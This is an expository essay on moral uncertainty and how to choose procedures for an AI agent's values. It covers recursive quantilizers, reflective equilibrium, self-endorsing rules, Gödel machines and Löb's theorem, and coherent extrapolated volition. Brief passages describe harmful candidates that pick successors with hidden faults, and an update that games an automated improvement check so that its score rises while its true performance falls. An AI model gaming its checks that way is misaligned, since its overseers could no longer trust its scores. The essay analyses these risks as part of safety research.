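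Andrew Sepielli takes the need for guidance more seriously in a 2014 article in The Philosophers' Magazine. He wants a morality that he can use when he is uncertain, so he has developed higher-order rules, but he can be uncertain about those rules too. In everyday life this regress ends because at some level we stop being consciously uncertain. Sepielli wouldn't bet his life on which notes a guitar's strings are tuned to, but he can play a chord on one without hesitating. On a banjo he has to work it out. He doesn't think this solves the moral problem. If a doctor is unsure whether a medicine is safe for your child, a rush of confidence after a large coffee doesn't make prescribing it less reckless.

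Sepielli concludes that higher-order rules postpone recklessness without eliminating it. He still thinks a leap of faith is better at a higher level, because it takes account of more of the rules that one finds plausible. The warning example supports him when the rules compromise. An agent that stops at level 3 leaves only 0.08 in dispute, compared with 10 if it had picked a moral theory at the start. If the rules are "take the lowest" and "take the highest", 10 stays in dispute wherever the agent stops, so the extra levels don't help.

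### Learning without a perfect teacher

The calculations so far use credences and rules that the designer supplies. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposes that a system should learn these, along with every level above them. *Learning Normativity* (Demski 2020) starts from how children learn a language. They hear plenty of mistakes, their teachers can't state all the rules of grammar, and any correction may be wrong, yet nearly all of them learn to speak well. Demski hopes that machines could learn in a similar way how they should act and think.

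Two of Demski's requirements explain most of the others. The first is that the system can't treat any feedback as perfect, so it must be able to conclude that any particular instruction or correction was mistaken. It might learn that its teacher's judgments get worse just before lunch, or that people who call a booking "weird" sometimes mean that it is unusual and sometimes that it is bad. The second is that no loss function, the measure of error a system is trained to reduce, is assumed to be perfect. A designer who can't write down the right values can have the system learn them, but she then needs a measure of how well it learns. If it learns that measure too, she needs another. Demski wants one system that learns at all these levels and shares what it learns between them, since nobody could teach infinitely many levels separately.

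People should also be able to criticise how the system reaches its answers. The designer might want to object when the agent books the flamenco show only because the bullring's website is down. An ordinary Bayesian learner makes poor use of such criticism. If the designer deletes one bad hypothesis, the learner doesn't lower the probabilities of similar ones, and even raises them slightly when it rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

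Demski's first attempt at a design used *quantilizers*. A quantilizer takes options from a supposedly safe source, such as imitations of human choices, scores them, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction. If the source produced 1,000 itineraries and the fraction was a tenth, the agent would book one of the best 100. It would benefit from the score without relying entirely on the top itinerary, which might rank first because of an error in the score.

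In the recursive version, each candidate contains a score, a safe source, a fraction and an answer to the original question. Three candidates supply the score, source and fraction for selecting a new candidate, and the process repeats until the mix of candidates stops changing. Feedback on a booking, a score or a way of judging scores can change which starting mixes the system considers likely.

By Demski's own criteria, this design did well on learning at all levels and on not relying on a perfect loss function. Its biggest failure was being unable to reinterpret feedback. The designer had to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the system, and that translation stayed fixed even if the system later learned better ways to interpret people. Demski also worried that harmful candidates in the starting mix at the top of the hierarchy could select innocent-looking successors with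 hidden faults and then disappear. People's criticism would then reach the successors but not the candidates responsible.

A month later, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski proposed that people provide the starting source and score. The first round would take feedback literally, and later rounds could reinterpret it. But he found new problems and began to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point. If one option in 10,000 from the safe source is catastrophic, choosing from the best tenth raises the risk to at most one in 1,000. If each round's output became the safe source for the next, that limit would rise to one in 100 after the second round and would guarantee nothing after the fourth. Demski also expected many value systems to be equally coherent, each able to correct small departures from itself. A poor start could lead the system to settle into the wrong one. Its final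 view of bulls could then depend on its starting point, for the same reason that the two agents with different values of *k* diverged.

Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, who reviewed the proposal in 2021, similarly argue that a single level that accepts feedback about itself would stop the regress, but its conclusions would depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and different self-examining systems might reach different ones. They also question the comparison with language, because no single ideal of correct usage covers both journalism and fiction. If ethics is like that, a system that looks for one correct way to treat bulls is making a mistake. People are also often worse at judging abstract methods than concrete cases. The designer can tell that a booking was wrong much more easily than she can tell whether the agent is learning how to learn in the right way. At high levels, then,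 the agent would mostly rely on its own way of extending lessons from lower levels.

### Fixed assumptions and fixed hardware

A reader of a companion essay objected to Demski that even a system that can revise anything needs some formal framework to define what counts as a stable result, and it can't revise that framework. Demski accepted that something would stay fixed and compared it to computer hardware. Unlike a lump of matter, a programmable computer has a rigid structure, but that structure assumes very little about the programs it will run. Even people who design programming languages to be as flexible as possible usually leave the hardware alone. He contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every possible computer program as a hypothesis. It can learn a huge range of patterns, but it can never learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way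 to weigh hypotheses. Demski wanted something between the two, with a fixed learning system underneath that could still learn any way of choosing hypotheses.

The reader replied that human brains also keep learning in their own way, whether or not their owners approve, but that an advanced AI might need to consider running on different hardware. The old hardware would still have to carry out the change, like the interpreter that installs its own replacement.

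How much a design's fixed part assumes matters more than whether it has one. A processor passes the earlier test of neutrality, but recursive quantilizers fix much more. They always choose at random from a top fraction, which reflects a view about how to balance better results against the risk of disaster. They also start with a source and a score that somebody had to provide. A designer who gives bulls no weight and one who gives them equal weight could use the same processor, but they would have good reason to argue about what went into that first score.

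## Procedures that endorse themselves

The designer has not yet tried arguing in a circle, one of the options in the sceptics' trilemma. She could look for a *self-endorsing procedure*, one that selects itself when she uses it to choose between procedures. If someone asks why she chose it, she can answer without appealing to a higher-level procedure. Choosing this way also looks less arbitrary than tossing a coin, as long as some procedures don't select themselves.

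Too many procedures may endorse themselves. Suppose the travel agent takes its weight for animal suffering entirely from surveys, and the designer runs a survey to find out whether it should. Most people may well reply that ordinary people's views ought to decide the weight. If she consults the best systematic arguments instead, she may find a good argument for following arguments. Both procedures would then endorse themselves, although one sets the weight at 0.1 and the other at 0.9.

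### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, never in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. On this view, a designer cannot have a procedure that depends on nothing disputed, but she can examine the surveys while relying on arguments, and later examine the arguments while relying on her judgments about particular cases.

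Beliefs that support one another in this way may be sturdier than they seem. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, by the philosopher of science John Norton, describes a structure of six rods joined only by taut cords. It stands, although it looks as if it should collapse because no rod touches another.

Nelson Goodman turned the idea into a method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the particular inferences we accept, and a particular inference by showing that it fits our rules. When they conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the state in which principles and judgments fit together *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose the designer believes that equal pain counts equally, that booking a bullfight is wrong, and that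 a hotel may poison the rats in its kitchen. Her principle supports the judgment about the bull but conflicts with the one about the rats. She might qualify the principle, change her mind about the rats, or decide that the danger to guests' health justifies the poisoning. She can also apply the method to itself, since "adjust principles and judgments to each other" is a principle too. It may fit her judgments about how people have corrected moral mistakes.

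Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, gives a similar defence in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). To decide whether to trust Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, and his own brain, he considers how well each has worked and whether natural selection could have produced a brain that gets things right. He has to use that same brain to do this ("What else could I possibly use?"), and his reasons eventually form a loop. For example, he expects the future to resemble the past because that expectation has worked before.

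Yudkowsky thinks this differs from declaring an assumption off limits, because someone who examines a principle using everything they know may find that it fails. He also contrasts it with a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams." Nobody could learn the mass of an atom from the sheet, because the way the sentences got there had nothing to do with atoms. Natural selection does explain why brains would tend to be right about some things, even though we need our brains to understand the explanation.

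### Methods that recommend a rival

David Lewis gave the test a precise form in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a systematic way of using evidence to decide how strongly to believe things. One can use it to estimate any quantity, including the accuracy of inductive methods. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival.

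Lewis argued that we should trust only immodest methods, which are those that give no rival a higher estimated accuracy than their own. If you trust a method that rates a rival as more accurate, you should follow its advice and switch, so your trust can't last. He compared such a method to a consumer magazine that rates a competing magazine above itself. But he didn't think immodesty was enough. He borrowed the example of a fortune teller who checks whether crystal gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball and seeing the answer "Yes".

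Adam Elga develops the magazine example in a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). Suppose a magazine advises readers to buy only toaster X but also to follow a rival magazine, which advises them to buy only toaster Y, so that nobody can follow all of its advice. Elga argues that an inductive method that recommends a competing method is incoherent for the same reason, since the two methods require different beliefs after some possible series of experiences.

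He criticizes *conciliatory* views, which might appeal to a designer who wants neutrality. They hold that when someone whose judgment you respect disagrees with you, you should move at least a little towards their opinion. The travel agent could follow this rule by adjusting the weight it gives to bulls whenever a competent person objected. But suppose a competent person objects to the rule itself and thinks that people should stick to conclusions they have reasoned out well. Following the rule would then require the agent to move away from it. Moving only slightly doesn't avoid the problem, because that can still change how the agent should respond to the next disagreement.

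Elga concludes that a conciliatory view must make an exception for itself. He doesn't think the exception is arbitrary, because any fundamental rule, one that no other rule governs, has to be "dogmatic with respect to its own correctness" to give consistent advice. A system with such a rule can still change its methods. An agent instructed to use surveys for two years and arguments afterwards has one instruction for each year. Its instructions would conflict only if it also had to use surveys in the third year.

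Giving each rule an exception for claims that contradict it may not be enough. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum considers three rules with such exceptions: believe what reliable people tell you, believe what you perceive, and believe what follows from your other beliefs. Suppose a reliable friend tells you that either it is irrational to believe what people tell you or you have no hands. This doesn't contradict the first rule, so you believe it. You can see that you have hands, so you conclude that it is irrational to believe what people tell you. But you believed your friend's claim only because your friend told you. The three rules undermine one another even though none of them undermines itself, so a designer would have to test all of the agent's rules together.

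Self-endorsement is a real test, but it is harder for open-minded rules to pass than for closed-minded ones. A rule of deferring to respected critics about everything fails, while, as Elga points out, a stubborn rule that never treats disagreement as a reason to change one's mind passes easily.

### How many methods pass

Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether a bull in the ring feels fear as intensely as a person would. One has a credence of 0.7 that it does, and the other has a credence of 0.2. They measure accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with credence *p* who reports *q* expects a loss of

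*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

| Forecaster | Expected loss from reporting 0.7 | Expected loss from reporting 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Credence 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Both forecasters expect to do better with their own number. The same is true for every credence from 0 to 1, because (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The second forecaster's lower expected loss, 0.16 rather than 0.21, is no reason to prefer that forecaster, because someone who is completely certain expects a loss of zero, however wrong they are.

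The result depends on how the forecasters measure accuracy. If they use the plain difference between forecast and truth instead of its square, someone with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1. Under that measure, only credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 endorse themselves. The designer therefore has to choose a measure before running the test, and her choice may determine whether everyone passes or hardly anyone does.

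Lewis ran into this problem with a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. To predict how common something is, these methods add λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the possible kinds. Suppose the travel agent has heard from one customer who went to a bullfight, and that customer came home upset. With two kinds of customer, upset and not upset, and λ set to 2, the probability that the next one will be upset is 2/3. With λ set to 0 it is 1, so the agent would be certain after a single case. Lewis calculated that exactly one λ-method is immodest on any given sample, and that sometimes it is the one with λ at 0. He kept immodesty as a requirement and took this result as a reason to look for other methods or another measure of accuracy. But his calculation counted prediction errors in circumstances that the evidence had already ruled out.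 Without those, every λ-method is immodest, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

Some very strange methods also endorse themselves. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a rule that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before. By their standard, a long run of failures is strong evidence that the rule is about to succeed. Their reasoning is correct in some situations. If an urn starts with 10 red and 10 white balls and someone draws 3 red and 6 white without replacing them, the probability that the next ball is red rises to 7/11. If each draw instead has the same unknown chance of being red, and every value of that chance was equally likely at the start, the probability is 4/11. The creatures go wrong by treating the whole world like the first urn,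 and they can't discover the mistake by consulting their own rule.

Reflective equilibrium has a similar weakness. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected to Goodman in 1980 that some people accept the gambler's fallacy both as a rule and in particular cases. Someone who thinks a coin is "due" to land heads after a run of tails, and believes the same about coins in general, may have no conflict to resolve.

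### When circular support is acceptable

William Alston argued in the 1980s that we can't show that our senses are reliable without relying on them. You can check your eyesight with a ruler, but you have to look at the ruler. He thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses are in fact reliable, because people can learn things by looking without first establishing that their senses are reliable. But the crystal gazer can make the same conditional claim about her ball. Alston later argued, more practically, that it is reasonable to keep using the ways of forming beliefs that are well established in our society unless they lead to serious conflicts, because we have no better alternative. This probably excludes the crystal ball, but it is permissive enough that Alston used it to defend beliefs based on Christian religious experience.

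Paul Boghossian set a stricter condition. He distinguished arguments that assume their conclusion from *rule-circular* arguments, which only use the rule they are defending. He accepted some rule-circular arguments for rules that a person must follow to have a certain concept. Suppose someone grants that the bull is bleeding and that if it is bleeding it is in pain, but sees no reason to conclude that it is in pain. We would doubt that they understood the word "if". Boghossian's condition might therefore justify the step Carroll's tortoise refused to take. It doesn't settle the designer's choice of *k*, because people who disagree about how far to trust arguments can understand moral words equally well.

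Two designers might each be justified in using a different procedure. In another chapter of Feldman and Warfield's collection, Alvin Goldman argues that people in different communities can justifiably accept different principles of reasoning, even if only one set of principles is correct. On this view, neither designer need be irrational, but one of their agents would still be treating bulls wrongly.

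### Rules that survive their own vote

Self-endorsement also applies to groups that can vote on their own voting rules. Suppose the travel firm's ethics board has five members and can change the agent's values, or its own voting rule, only if the number who agree reaches a set threshold. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a threshold *self-stable* if no other threshold has enough supporters to meet it.

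Suppose two members most want a threshold of 3 votes and three most want 5. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each member likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the threshold is 3, the three members who want 5 have enough votes to replace it. If it is 4, three members want to raise it and two want to lower it, but neither group has four votes. If it is 5, only two members want a change. Thresholds of 1 and 2 fail because everyone prefers 3. The board therefore has two self-stable rules, 4 and 5, and will keep either one if it starts with it. The difference could matter to the bulls, since under a threshold of 5 a single member can block any change in how the agent treats them.

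Some groups have no self-stable threshold. Barberà and Jackson work out each voter's favourite threshold from how likely that voter is to want change. In one of their examples, three of five voters want a threshold of 2, one wants 3 and one wants 4. If the threshold is 2, the two voters who want a higher one can raise it. If it is 3, the three who want 2 can lower it. If it is 4, four voters want to lower it, which is enough to do so. Thresholds of 1 and 5 also fail because all five voters want to change them.

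A separate rule for amendments solves this problem. Barberà and Jackson prove that deciding ordinary questions by majority and changing the voting rule only by unanimous agreement is always self-stable. This arrangement, a simple form of constitutional entrenchment, is stable because any one voter can block reform, which doesn't make it a good way to decide questions. They say they aim to explain which constitutions can last, not to rank them. If the amendment rule is easier to meet, voters can undo a demanding voting rule, as happened in California. School bonds there needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, a proposition to lower it to 55% passed with 53.4%.

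Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, applies a stricter test, in which a rule must select itself from any finite set of rival rules, whatever the voters prefer. He proves that among rules that respect unanimous agreement and treat all options alike, only dictatorships pass. A dictator who likes the results of her own rule can choose to keep it. *Self-selective social choice functions*, a follow-up to his work, uses a constitution to exclude inefficient rules before the comparison begins. That may allow less dictatorial rules to select themselves, but it requires someone to write the constitution.

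### Proving that a rewrite is safe

A designer might ask for proof rather than a good estimate or a vote. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms about its hardware, initial code, environment and the utility function it has to maximise. It searches for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would yield more utility than keeping the current code. The utility of keeping the current code includes the chance of finding a better program later, so the machine doesn't switch for a small improvement if continuing to search has higher expected utility.

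Every rewrite meets the machine's own standard, but that standard comes from the axioms it started with. Suppose its utility function gives animal suffering a weight of 0.1. The machine could change the weight to 0.5 only if it proved that the change would increase utility as measured with the original weight. That might be possible if customers paid more to an agent that cared about animals, but the fact that 0.5 was the right weight wouldn't be enough.

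Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows how serious this limit can be. Let *S* be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let *X* be any statement in it. Löb proved that if *S* proves "if *S* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *S* also proves *X*. Suppose *S* could prove that everything it proves is true. It would then prove "if *S* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. Any system that can prove that everything it proves is true is therefore inconsistent, so its proofs shouldn't be trusted.

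This matters when a machine hands control to a successor that will act on its own proofs. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains, the machine has to establish in advance that all of the successor's judgments will be correct, not just approve one particular action. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, Löb's theorem is an obstacle. The machine may be able to verify a successor with weaker axioms, but after many generations there could be little reasoning power left. Researchers have found ways around this, including infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle, and offers two that avoid it.

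*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) puts less weight on the problem, because AI has moved from logical proof to statistical learning and proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities. Löb's theorem doesn't stop a system from giving its own reasoning a high probability of being right. But automated checks on learning systems have a related limit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no check that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject every other update. For any such check, someone can write an update that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. Testing a limited list of updates for a limited time restores the guarantee, but only for the test score. The agent's true performance can get worse with each update while its score goes up.

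### What has to come from outside

The designer can still use self-endorsement to reject procedures. Before she installs a rule for revising the agent's values, she can apply it to the choice of rules and discard it if it selects a different one. This check takes little effort and would rule out unlimited deference to critics. She needs another standard to choose among the remaining rules.

A record of success that other people can check is the most obvious one. Yudkowsky says he would take a scripture's account of its own divine origin more seriously if the scripture had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry. In Norton's structure, too, three of the six rods rest on the table. The two forecasters could compare their real scores on hundreds of claims about animals that scientists later settled, and one of them would probably do better, but no such scores exist for moral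 weights. The designer could ask which method would have led people to reject slavery sooner, since almost everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong. But when she decides which other changes in moral opinion were improvements, she will often take sides in the kind of dispute she hoped to avoid.

She could restrict the starting point instead. Rawls began with considered judgments, which are made calmly and without a personal stake. This restriction excludes some prejudices but leaves plenty of disagreement about animals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar difficulty for procedures that idealise a person's values and then endorse themselves.

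The designer could also use each procedure's second choice. Herodotus reports that after the battle of Salamis the Greek commanders voted on who had served best. Each put himself first, but most put Themistocles second. In a similar vote among forecasters with credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, both of the others would put the one at 0.5 second, because each expects a higher Brier loss from credences further from their own. This gives the designer a winner that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of themselves. But it also favours whoever is in the middle, and adding a few forecasters with credences near zero would move the middle.

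## Asking what people would want after reflection

The designer could look to the people her agent serves for an outside standard. Customers who book a bullfight may not know how the bull dies, or may never have asked themselves whether it matters. She could tell the agent to act on what they would want if they knew more and had thought it over. This requires an *idealisation procedure*, a specified way of improving a person's knowledge and reflection. Whatever the improved person wants then counts as what the actual person should value.

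The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which concerns a superintelligent AI that could reshape the world. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't really help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

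### What the definition contains

Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. If Fred knew more, he would choose box B instead of box A. Thinking faster also includes thinking longer and better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

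The clause about the people we wish we were covers desires we would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The clause about growing up together accounts for the way people form their values with other people, which a prediction of what Fred would think alone in a padded cell would leave out.

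Under the rest of the definition, the AI acts where these predictions converge and where different people's wishes support one another. Where humanity's choices are still unpredictable, it leaves the options open and waits. It considers only the desires that people would want it to consider, and it can rewrite its own procedure if they would want that.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust a prediction. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to your present self. If a customer would cancel the bullfight on hearing that the bull dies, the distance is short. If she would cancel only after years of education and argument, the distance is medium. At long distance,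 her present self could not understand the wish at all.

### A starting point that can replace itself

CEV is only a starting procedure. Once the AI has a rough estimate of what humanity wants, it works out what humanity would want it to run instead. That might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or no AI of this kind at all. The programmers' first version only has to work well enough to find its own replacement.

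Yudkowsky wanted to avoid hijacking humanity's future, since programmers have no special claim to decide it. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. Advising them to adopt his values would be useless, but he could advise them to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. They might give him the same advice, so he took it himself. This is a good argument for choosing a procedure over an answer, because it appeals even to people who agree on almost nothing else.

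He didn't claim that the procedure would be neutral: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also wrote that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," meaning that the AI can't find out what humanity wants until someone has defined wanting precisely enough for a machine to work with. He accepted that different satisfactory definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard. This didn't trouble him much, provided that people ended up somewhere good to live. But someone has to judge what is good, and the standard for that may differ between endpoints.

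### The choices that remain

One of these choices is whose volition to extrapolate. Yudkowsky starts with the people alive today and lets their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees, so bulls have no vote at the start. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, defends leaving other mammals out on the grounds that extrapolated animals might want terrible things and that giving them a vote from the start could make a mistake permanent. It adds that if animals deserve a say, people's extrapolated wishes should reveal it.

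As Arbital acknowledges, the same arguments could justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. The reason for including all other humans but not other mammals is largely political, since other mammals can't sponsor the project or get angry if it ignores them. This reasoning may help keep the peace among humans, but anyone who thinks a bull's interests matter whether or not it can protest will reject it. A reader's comment on the article lists other ways to distribute influence: to people in proportion to their present power, to everyone who has ever lived, to future generations, or to every creature a machine could plausibly extrapolate.

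People could disagree just as much about what counts as knowing more. The customer could learn how long the fight lasts and what happens in the bull's nervous system. With advanced enough technology, she could also feel something like the bull's pain. People who think animal pain matters would probably call this knowledge, while others might call it emotional manipulation. If she would still go to the fight after learning the facts but not after feeling the pain, whether she gets the booking depends on how knowledge is defined.

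The procedure also has to combine people's wishes when they conflict. Yudkowsky's original rule takes into account the strength of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Suppose that, after reflection, 60 people in 100 would want bullfights to continue with a strength of 1 each, 10 would want them to stop with a strength of 10 each, and the rest wouldn't care. If everyone's wish counts equally, the bullfights continue by 60 to 10. If wishes are weighted by strength, they stop by 100 to 60. If nobody's wish can count for more than 5, they continue by 60 to 50. According to Arbital, a small group that strongly opposes hurting animals would probably prevail, because few other people would gain much from hurting them. That outcome depends on giving strong feelings a lot of weight.

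Finally, Yudkowsky proposed that preventing something should take less agreement than steering humanity towards a specific future, because extrapolations become less trustworthy as they get further from our present selves. If our incomprehensible descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, that may be no reason to fill our lives with it, but it probably is a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. The caution seems sensible, but it favours some views over others. Someone who thinks the best future is a very particular one, such as a universe full of beings designed to be as happy as possible, would need nearly everyone's agreement, while a much smaller group could block it. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the core of the proposal because they might make the starting procedure too hard to replace.

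If people's wishes don't cohere, the AI isn't supposed to force an answer. The programmers may also switch it off if they can't accept the result, and start again with a different group or an idealised human. Yudkowsky would allow them three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). But this figure depends only on the number of options and not on how much they differ, so a choice between permanent bullfighting and none counts as only one bit.

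### Which improved self

Even working out what one person would want after reflection is difficult. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines *idealising subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, an idealised version of you would value it. On this view, the idealised self's valuing is what makes something valuable, so no values exist independently of it. We therefore can't choose a procedure for idealising you by testing how well it detects such values, as we might test a thermometer against the temperature.

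Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The patterns aren't conscious, and he can't explain their appeal to a human except to say that they are a bit like happiness. The actual Joe can create either these patterns or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that the actual Joe can't understand, or he may have become an alien who happens to have started out as Joe.

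Even a book can raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel with no false statements or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. You might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards you would say that it had opened your eyes. An idealisation procedure has to include the novel or leave it out, and Carlsmith considers three ways to settle such questions.

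The procedure might have a privileged standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, and full information is the most attractive candidate. It would correct a man who takes his robot dog to the park because he believes the dog is conscious and enjoying itself. But idealisation also has to settle conflicts between things people want for their own sake. If you can't rank loyalty against honesty using the facts you already know, it isn't clear why learning all the others would help. Two copies of you might also end up with different values because they learned the same facts in a different order. A designer could add requirements, such as empathy or a calm mood, but she would need a reason for choosing those. Full information also takes us oddly far from the person we started with. An ant with full information would be a kind of god, and we wouldn't usually consult a god like that about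 what the ant should value.

Instead, the procedure might be whatever method of idealisation you now endorse. But people are often torn about methods too, and telling them to use the best one is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule. This approach also treats your present opinion about methods as infallible and gives it an authority over your other attitudes that needs defending. Someone might favour a method that fixes their beliefs early and never lets them discover their mistakes. A defender of the approach might reply that they wouldn't choose that method if they were better informed.

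That reply leads to Carlsmith's remaining option, using the method your idealised self would choose. But you need a method to work out who that self is. Requiring the method to choose itself doesn't help much, since brainwashing could pass that test. You could have ten copies of yourself think for a thousand years, with ten more checking every step for another thousand. But why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? In practice, we stop checking a calculation when it is probably close enough to the right answer. Here the output is supposed to *make* the answer right, so there is no separate right answer to compare it with.

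### Why idealise at all?

Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) raises a more basic objection, which Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out and tries to answer. We change a watch's battery so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it. Similarly, improving people's desires makes sense if there are independent truths for those desires to track, but subjectivists deny that there are. They have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but these often lead to bad results. Idealised desires give more plausible results, but Enoch thinks subjectivists choose them for that reason alone, which makes the choice ad hoc.

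Sobel replies that the improvement tracks what each option would be like. To find out which ice cream you like best, you might clean your palate between flavours, make sure you are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps help ensure that you are responding to the flavour itself and not to the lingering taste of toothpaste, and they don't assume that one flavour is truly the best for you. Likewise, a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Subjectivists therefore have their own reason to prefer informed desires.

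This seems a good reason for telling Fred about the diamond, but it covers only part of CEV. The customer can picture the bullfight accurately without becoming the person she wishes she were or growing up further with the rest of humanity, so those changes need some other justification. After Sobel's article, Enoch maintained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remains, and the philosopher Dale Dorsey argued that subjectivism does call for idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think.

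### Convergence, vagueness and small steps

Carlsmith allows that all the reasonable ways of working out what one person would want after reflection may give the same answer, though this is as unproven as the claim that rational agents in general will converge. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes a growing tendency in discussions of AI risk to distrust even other humans with great power, no matter how much they reflect on their values first.

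Some vagueness may be tolerable, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. The designer could likewise rule out torturing bulls for no reason, if people would reject it under nearly every plausible procedure for reflection. Bullfights are harder because some people value them as art or tradition, and how much weight people would give art and tradition after reflection may well depend on the procedure.

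AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a more practical approach in reply to Carlsmith's essay. He agreed that idealisation doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thought it could usefully guide people who are too busy fending off catastrophes to work that out directly. They could begin by imagining themselves without the risk of extinction or the most destructive conflicts. Those slightly improved selves could then choose the next small improvement, and so on. Carlsmith thought this a reasonable version to defer to. Nobody has to trust galaxy Joe immediately, and a designer could at least describe the first few steps.

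But a person could approve of every step and still reject the end result. Suppose each version of a customer accepts any change of up to 0.05 in *w*, the weight of animal suffering. Starting from 0.5, ten approved steps could take her to 0 or to 1, and her original self might be horrified by either. Christiano admitted that even the simplest steps are value-laden. A person has conflicting desires, and different ways of improving her circumstances could strengthen different ones. In a group, the early steps can change who holds power. He also expected the method to become much less useful after the most urgent problems were fixed, when people would have to decide which kinds of idealisation are best.

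Carlsmith responds by treating idealised selves as advisers. When a friend worried that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self's values. Who you become is partly up to you, and predicting what an improved version of you would be like doesn't settle the choice. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought it silly to argue with your own extrapolated volition, although he denied that CEV had any moral authority. The difference matters for the travel agent, because a customer can ignore a warning that she would probably regret the bullfight, but she has no such choice if the agent silently books the flamenco show because her idealised self would prefer it.

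### If there are moral truths

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them, even after reflection. Yudkowsky tried to allow for this by arguing that if some chain of moral reasoning would convince anyone who heard it with an open mind, extrapolated humanity would accept it too, though he thought such a chain probably doesn't exist. His argument doesn't cover moral truths that human minds tend to miss. If bulls' suffering counts as much as ours, but people would conclude that it counts a tenth as much however long they thought about it, CEV would converge on the wrong answer, and people's agreement would make that answer look correct.

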